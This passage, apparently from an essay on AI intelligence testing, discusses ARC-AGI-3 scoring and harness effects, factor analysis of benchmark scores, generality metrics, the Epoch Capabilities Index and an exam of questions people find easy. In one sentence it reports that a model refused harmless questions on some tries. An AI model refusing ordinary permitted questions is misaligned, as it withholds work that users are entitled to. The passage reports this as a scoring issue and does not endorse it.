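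A dispute over analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether the form of a test is hiding an ability. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

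Trouble with counting is a plausible explanation for a model's low score, and a tester can check it by giving the model a code interpreter, which can count letters but cannot spot an analogy by itself. If the score stays low, counting doesn't explain it. If the score recovers, the tester should still check that the model used the interpreter only for counting. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page, so this is probably easier for them. Millière and Rathkopf recommend also examining the model's internal workings to find out which part of the process failed.

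### Games without instructions

The clearest case of form affecting an AI score comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark's 135 games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the rules, the controls or what counts as winning, so it has to work them out by experiment and carry what it learns into later, harder levels.

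The designers removed many auxiliary demands. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and no conventions such as green for "go". They wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also guarded against false passes. They aimed for levels that random key presses would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some luck on the introductory ones. They rejected a game as too similar to another if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

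ARC-AGI-3 still requires "core knowledge", developmental psychologists' term for a basic grasp of objects, shapes and goals, as Chollet's earlier puzzles did. Players also need a rough idea of gravity and bouncing.

The controller could at least take this test, since each screen is just 4,096 numbers. But it would first have to discover that a patch of identical numbers moving across the grid is a single object. Its score would depend on both how quickly it learns and how much it already knew about objects, and a tester who saw only the score could not separate the two.

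### What a score of 100% means

*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), published when the benchmark launched in March, gave headline figures of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public in San Francisco try each game once, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% does not mean that a typical person wins every game.

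ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played the hardest did. Across all 25 games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%.

ARC Prize scores a player on efficiency as well as success, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. For each level, it finds the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It then calculates:

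level score = (human median / player's actions)<sup>2</sup>

The score is the square of the ratio between the human median number of actions and the player's number. A player that takes 20 actions where the human median is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trying everything until something works. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

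Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches the human median on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. A system's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so efficiency on the early levels cannot make up for missing the last one.

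ARC Prize revised these rules in April 2026. It had compared each player with the second-best person on a level and capped every level score at 100%. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match that person. The cap also meant that a player who fell short on one level would finish below 100%, even after easily beating the human standard on all the others. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median person and raised the cap to 115%. (Its published formula caps the ratio before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its explanation gives 115%.) The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

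Counting actions can still hide a slow but reliable learner. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. A system that could finish every level in six times the median would score zero, and even without the cut-off it would score less than 3%. The controller, which needs about a day to learn a chemical reactor, might well be such a system. ARC Prize would consider it right for this system to fail, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person does. Under the broader sense of AGI, the test could be missing a general intelligence.

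### What the harness threw away

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning to find out why.

The most common problem was that models noticed what a key did but failed to work out how the game as a whole worked. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. Sometimes a model cleared a level by luck. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with the wrong idea of what a click did, and that mistake got it stuck on the next level.

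In July, OpenAI reported another cause. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, which seemed strange for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

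A person in the same position would forget all their thoughts each time they pressed a key, and would have to work out the game again from a list of moves. The people in San Francisco did not have this handicap. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

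Lost reasoning could explain some of the earlier failures, but not all of them. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then go back to considering other games, as a player that loses its reasoning after every move probably would. But Claude Opus 4.7's theory about the click was already wrong when the model cleared the level. And even with its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored.

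### The same model in two harnesses

The best score in the standard test rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That rise doesn't show how much the form of the test matters, because the two scores came from different models. Comparing Povinelli's elephants with Happy has the same problem, because they were different animals. To isolate the effect of the form, a tester has to change only the harness and keep the model, the games and the amount of reasoning the same.

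ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on 55 unpublished games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort.

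| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, the harness changes the score by about 36 points. The often quoted comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% also changes the effort level, because the higher figure comes from the "high" setting. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, and the standard scores are somewhat erratic, since the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. But the gap is at least 35 points at every setting, which is far too large and consistent to be luck.

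Effort also matters much less when the model keeps its reasoning. In the provider's harness, scores vary by only about three points across effort levels, compared with 45 in the standard harness. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning can partly compensate by working things out again before each move, which takes effort. A tester who ran only the standard harness at low effort would have seen 17.5% and concluded that Astra was a poor learner.

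With its reasoning kept and effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In its notes, it reduced the games to a kind of algebra, with abbreviations for the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. Few people would play this way, but the method worked across dozens of unfamiliar games, so dismissing the result because the play was unusual would be mechanistic chauvinism.

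### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

ARC Prize kept the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If each model ran with its own maker's features, a difference in scores might come from those features rather than the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It reports scores from the provider's harness separately to show how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it.

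The argument about comparing models is good, but the same interface can put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. A model that keeps most of its working in hidden reasoning loses more than one that writes everything in its notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also raises the possibility that ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the July test did not give the models the identical interface it was meant to.

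ARC Prize's other argument is harder to accept. People didn't have to write good notes to score well, and a system can learn an unfamiliar game without them. Making note-writing a condition for general intelligence would exclude any mind that remembers by other means, even though it is a useful skill and a system that can manage on notes alone is more robust. ARC Prize explains in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI exactly the same procedure, to reduce false positives. Deleting a model's reasoning while leaving a person's memory intact does reduce false positives, but it also makes the test more likely to miss systems that have the ability.

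Ana Maria Constantin took the opposite view of the September result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), an article for The Next Web. However, the provider's harness only preserves and condenses what the model has already worked out, so it would have had nothing useful to preserve if Astra had learned nothing. The headline would be fair if the harness had contained strategies for the games.

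Some harnesses do so much that a model can pass without the ability being tested. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. A harness built by a team at Duke University is harder to judge. It lets a model search its own history with Python code, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. The team had developed the harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize took the uneven results as a sign that such harnesses don't carry over well to new games.

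In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. Two Claude models reached about 99% between them without any change to their internal settings. The models could therefore carry out the method, but the idea for it came partly from the people who built the harness.

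Chollet proposed a workable rule in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He admitted that different companies' settings make comparisons less equal, but accepted this if testers report the settings and the cost. His rule allows the Provider Adapter but excludes the recording of human moves. It also matches the test for excuses, since a general memory feature removes a demand without supplying the solution to a game.

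Later results show the same gap in other models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, using its provider's harness, but it scored 70.3% in the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in its provider's harness and 49.8% in the standard one. The two models are about 20 points apart in the standard harness but only 2.5 points apart in the providers' harnesses, which let them keep their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

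Even a smaller model can do well using written notes if its designers prepare it for the task. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize competition that uses an open-source model from the Qwen family. The entry keeps confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable code in its own files, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices rather than any single component, so the result shows that written notes can be enough to play these games well, but not how much of the skill belongs to the underlying model.

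## Comparing scores across unlike minds

Suppose a tester finds a fair way to give the same test to the controller and a person, and both score 60%. Decades of research on people let the tester predict from that score how the person will do on other tests. Nobody has comparable research on systems like the controller, so its 60% might predict very little. The two scores are comparable only if the test measures the same thing in both.

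### Where the general factor comes from

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g*, the general factor at the top of CHC theory, to explain why people's scores on different tests are correlated. Researchers often gauge its strength by finding the weighted total of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this total, known as the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

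That share depends on the correlations between the tests. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

[1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%. Ten unrelated tests would give 10%.

A person's *g* helps to predict school results, job performance and health, and different test batteries produce nearly the same *g*. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real mental capacity. The correlations between test scores would also appear if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small mental processes, or if improvement in one ability during childhood led to improvement in others.

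The factor also depends on who takes the tests. Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that nobody has or that everybody has equally. Drivers need to see the road, but if they all saw equally well, eyesight would not show up as a factor in driving.

With machines, the choice of test-takers can reverse a correlation. If five calculators score 100 on arithmetic and 0 on conversation, and five old chatbots score 0 on arithmetic and 30 on conversation, the correlation between the two tests is −1. Adding ten modern language models that score 95 on both tests changes it to about +0.3. Likewise, a factor found in people's scores describes how people differ, and machines may differ in other ways.

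### When the same score means different things

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of ability get the same scores on average, whichever group they belong to. More strictly, once we know someone's ability, knowing their group should not change our prediction of their score at all:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

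Equal scores on a digit span test don't show that a person and a computer program have similar abilities. In the test, an examiner reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats it. Most adults can manage about seven, while a short program can repeat a million. If a programmer limits the program's storage to seven digits, it matches an ordinary adult, but only because of a line of code, whereas the adult's score reflects a general limit on memory. The adult can also follow a long sentence and add up a bill without writing anything down, and the program can do neither.

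To check for invariance, researchers can model each score as a starting value, plus the ability multiplied by a number called a loading, plus error. Invariance requires the starting values and loadings to be the same in both groups. In people, digit span has a positive loading on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Making the program better at other memory tasks would not lengthen the list it can store, so its loading is zero.

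*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) treats working memory and processing speed as not very informative concepts for AI systems, yet the Hendrycks battery gives each of them 10% of the total score. GPT-5 gets four points out of ten for working memory, but that doesn't show it has the difficulties we would expect in a person with the same score.

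Researchers could compare hundreds of people with hundreds of language models to see whether a test behaves the same way in both groups. They could not do this for the controller, because a single system has no correlations to analyse.

### One strong factor in language models

There are enough language models to run factor analysis on their scores, and recent studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks, and Krakauer analysed five. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard to compare six structures. The structure that best predicted unseen answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, though it did not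 explain some of the links between particular benchmarks.

Earlier studies disagreed more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and others found three factors in 2023, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

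| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variation the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues (2026) | Over 4,000 | 6 | One general, six specific | – |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% |
| Burnell and others (2023) | 29 | Tasks from the HELM benchmark | Three | – |

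The 90% figure does not show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Part of it comes from mixing old models with new ones. Suppose companies raise models' scores on chess puzzles and on poetry by ten points a year through separate work. Over several years the two scores will be almost perfectly correlated, even if the skills have nothing in common. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

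Removing the trend doesn't make the models independent of one another. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A sample of 4,000 entries therefore looks more precise than it is, and the base models with the most derivatives have the most influence on the result. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for this in part of their analysis, and found that information about who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did.

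Even models from different companies are usually trained on much of the same internet text, and their makers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a link between how similarly models generate text and how often they fail together.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. Its share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the small-sample results as provisional.

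Another piece of Krakauer's evidence for specialisation is largely a product of arithmetic. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. But all five tests count almost equally towards that factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

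*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible explanations for the factor that would produce much the same benchmark scores. One underlying ability might improve a model at everything. Or the abilities might be separate, and companies might pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

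Epoch AI found a little evidence for separate abilities. The first component in its data explained about half the variation. A second, barely significant component distinguished models that were good at using computers to carry out tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest on it, which fits the company's focus on coding. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no company has trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor.

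We would learn little about the controller from either explanation. Even if one ability accounts for language models' scores, a system with a different design and training could still have separate abilities, or a general ability that language benchmarks don't measure.

### Generality without a population

A tester can do without a population by looking at which tasks a single agent solves. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that tests should measure generality instead of intelligence. It points out that two systems can have the same average score when one fails only the easiest tasks and the other only the hardest. It favours a metric that Hernández-Orallo, who helped design the anytime test, introduced with colleagues in 2021.

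The metric requires a difficulty rating, h, for every task. We write ψ(h) for the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent solves. Then:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ<sup>2</sup>)

Generality: Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of an agent's successes against task difficulty, so it measures how much the agent can do. Spread measures how far the agent's successes depart from a clean cut-off in difficulty. An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality. Missing easy tasks while solving harder ones increases the spread.

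| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All up to difficulty 3, then half up to 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Half at every difficulty up to 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

For the second agent, the integral of h ψ(h) is 0.5 × 8<sup>2</sup> / 2 = 16, so its spread is √(2 × 16 − 4<sup>2</sup>) = 4. The two agents have equal capability, but the first is four times as general because its successes depend more closely on difficulty.

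Dhar and colleagues print a version of the formula that works less well. It measures how far the difficulties of solved tasks lie from their average, so an agent that solved everything up to difficulty 8 would count as less general than one that solved everything up to 4. Under the 2021 formula, both agents are perfectly general and the first has twice the capability.

This approach is useful for unfamiliar minds because it needs no human baseline and a simple agent can be fully general within its limits. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, and this choice affects the scores. The controller would get the same results as the second agent if half the tasks at every difficulty were in words and it solved all the others up to difficulty 8. If only a tenth of the tasks were in words, the controller's capability would rise to 7.2 and its generality to about 0.42. With no tasks in words,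 its generality would be infinite.

Somebody also has to rate how difficult each task is. A tester could use a property of the task, such as its number of parts or steps, or count how many test-takers fail it. If those test-takers are people, the ratings again use humans as the norm. People find it easy to spot a kettle and hard to multiply twelve-digit numbers, and a machine may find the opposite. Suppose an agent solves every task that people rate from 4 to 8 and none that they rate below 4. Its generality is about 0.18, the lowest possible for an agent with its capability on a scale that ends at 8. If we reversed the scale, the same successes would make it perfectly general.

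### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues replace the single difficulty rating with 18 scales, each for a different demand a task can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how much time it takes. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, records how likely a guess is to be wrong. A task can then get a high rating for one demand and zero for another, as when a hard logic puzzle requires no knowledge of chemistry.

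They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on every scale, using descriptions and examples of each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the researchers' consensus.

The ratings show that a benchmark's name can be a poor description of what it tests. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning but also places considerable demands on several other abilities, so two systems could both score 60% on it for entirely different reasons.

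Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale. An ability of 4.3 means the model has a 50% chance of answering a level 4.3 question correctly, as long as the question's other demands are no higher. The estimate uses only that model's own results, so it doesn't change when testers add other models to the sample, as factors can.

The ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues compared predictions based on the 19 ratings with those of two methods that used the wording of the questions. Each figure in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

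| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word-based statistics | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Demand ratings have the biggest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where testers most need predictions, but they are less reliable there for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

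The scales used by Zhou and colleagues have a human norm built into them. They describe their ability estimates as independent of any population. The estimates are independent of the other AI systems, but the levels are based on how many people could answer a question correctly. Roughly one person in 100 could at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, the levels run approximately from primary school to postgraduate study. Zhou and colleagues did not test people to place each question, so the ratings are only estimates of human difficulty.

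Human difficulty scales evidently work well enough for language models, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. They might not work for the controller, even on tasks it could read. A tester could check whether the controller's success rate falls steadily as a demand rises. If it does, the scale describes something that makes tasks harder for the controller too. If its successes are scattered across the levels, the tester should not calculate an ability from them.

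### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts both models and benchmarks on one scale without asking what people find difficult. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

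C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from models' results, so a benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The numbers have no absolute meaning. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

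Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has the gentler slope, so a model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

The formula assumes that a model with higher capability will do better on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, says that one number obviously cannot capture everything a model can do. It uses a single number for simplicity and finds that this predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, with some exceptions. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved identifying places from images.

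A system unlike the others could break the assumption. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. The system scores 5% on the easy benchmark and 95% on the hard one. The first result implies a capability of about 91 and the second about 189. A capability of 140, the midpoint, would predict 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, almost the reverse of the actual scores.

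In practice, the controller would probably not get an index. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores, adjusted to a common scale, fall between 10% and 90%, and the controller would score near zero on almost every benchmark. A specialised model that qualified could also get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ*.

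Human choices still shape the index, although it contains no human scores. People wrote the benchmarks for purposes that mattered to them. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, as happened with the subdivided domains in the 40-domain example.

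The general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cybersecurity index. A model could be exceptionally good at breaking into computers and score barely higher on the general index as a result.

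## Where current AI systems pass and fail

The controller is imaginary, so nobody can check whether a human-centred test would miss it. Language models are the nearest real case. The best of them have solved problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve, yet they still miscount objects in a picture. If these models are generally capable, a test made up mostly of counting objects in pictures would fail to show it.

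### Mathematics nobody had done

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A score so close to the maximum can't show how much harder a problem the model could solve.

Benchmarks built from unsolved problems aren't limited to what people can already do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a separate set of such problems, which mathematicians contributed because they wanted the answers. The contributors estimated that the best-qualified mathematician, working full time, would need from a few weeks to ten years for an even chance of success, depending on the problem. People still choose the problems, but a computer program written for each one checks proposed solutions, so a correct answer counts even if people don't recognise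 the reasoning behind it.

In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions. It produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it was given, though few mathematicians could match its success rate on a list like that.

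djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in about six months of 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models. As that case shows, some of the credit belongs to people who worked with the models.

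When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, it cannot have memorised the answer, which rules out the simplest kind of false pass. There is also some evidence of transfer between distant subjects. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, who found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about how systems behave over time. The new uses stunned Sauer, although the model had learned the trick from people.

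Although mathematics has many branches, it would be one or two entries on a list of 40 domains like the one used earlier to compare X with an adult. These results show great depth and a good deal of flexibility within mathematics, but we can't infer from them how well the same model would do tasks in a kitchen.

### Guessing the next word

Some people train for years to solve mathematical problems, but hardly anyone practises next-token prediction, which is guessing the next word or piece of a word in a text. Language models do this trillions of times in training. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared them with people in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. One experiment counted how often the first guess was right, and the other estimated how much probability people gave to the right answer. People did worse in both, even against fairly small models.

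Text prediction may seem to be a general measure on which machines passed people years ago, because text covers almost every subject and predicting it well takes some knowledge of all of them. The scoring also gives no extra weight to what people find important. An examiner would ask for the date in "The Peace of Westphalia ended the war in 1648", but a model in training also has to predict "ended" and "the".

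The small models also beat people at predicting the next token, though they were poor at arithmetic, following instructions and most other tasks they were tested on. A test of general intelligence with human performance as the pass mark would therefore have passed them wrongly. Many tokens depend on spelling, grammar and how common a word is, and a model can gain a large lead on these without understanding much of what it reads. People were also new to the task and unused to giving probabilities, like the students who faced Ayumu without his practice. The result is good evidence that human-centred tests leave out things that machines do better than us, but weak evidence that those machines have general intelligence.

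### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects the opposite kind of task. The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that people can answer without expertise, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four.

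Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers a question correctly on five of its six tries, the usual score for that question is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong answer, so the chance of four correct tries is one in three.

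| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and procedures | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

The five models average about 86% on the stricter score. This is better than it sounds, because a model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would score only 85%. The real errors are less random, since about half the shortfall across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Yet a model that failed one version usually handled the other three perfectly, which suggests that it did not simply lack the ability.

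Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its stricter score fell by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. If the model misreads the picture, extra reasoning starts from the wrong facts. An examiner who tested its logic with diagrams could easily mistake these visual errors for errors in reasoning.

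Some failures had nothing to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model should not refuse harmless questions. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could count the mugs.

### What the people got wrong

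Four people tried the original question in each family, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. On the questions that made it into the exam, they were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try.

The choice of questions makes this more striking. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 families and removed 64 because fewer than three of the four people had answered the original question correctly. The exam therefore leaves out the questions people found hardest and keeps the ones a model got wrong, yet most of the models still scored higher than the people. The people were never given all four versions four times each, but with 90.8% accuracy per attempt and independent errors, a person would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people who understand a question usually still understand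 it when they see it again, but there is too little evidence to call 86% subhuman.

Discarding those 64 families was reasonable for an exam about basic reliability, but it also shows how the choice of questions shapes the results of a human-centred test. In one apparently discarded case, three of the four people missed or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. In another, three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. A machine-centred examiner could collect questions like these, drop any that models found difficult, and publish an exam that people often failed in ways that seemed absurd.

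Models also tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies across 19 types. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest. This may be partly due to how Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions. To make a model fail at logic, an author probably has to write a long, fiddly question that will be hard for people too, whereas a simple picture is enough to make a model fail at vision.

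Models show weaknesses in vision even on questions that weren't chosen because models had failed them. *HumanSightBench* (2026) confirmed that people could answer its 2,876 visual questions, without considering how models did, and still found consistent weaknesses in models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 puzzles that involve scanning a picture, such as counting its separate regions. GPT-5.5 had the best score of any model, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

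Those scores date from July and may already overstate people's lead over AI. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable's stricter score rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. But a tester who had used only the July puzzles would have ranked the summer's strongest models far below any sighted adult, and would have had no hint of what the same kind of system was about to do in mathematics. In the available evidence, this is about the closest case to a human-centred benchmark missing non-human general intelligence.

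### Inventing a training method

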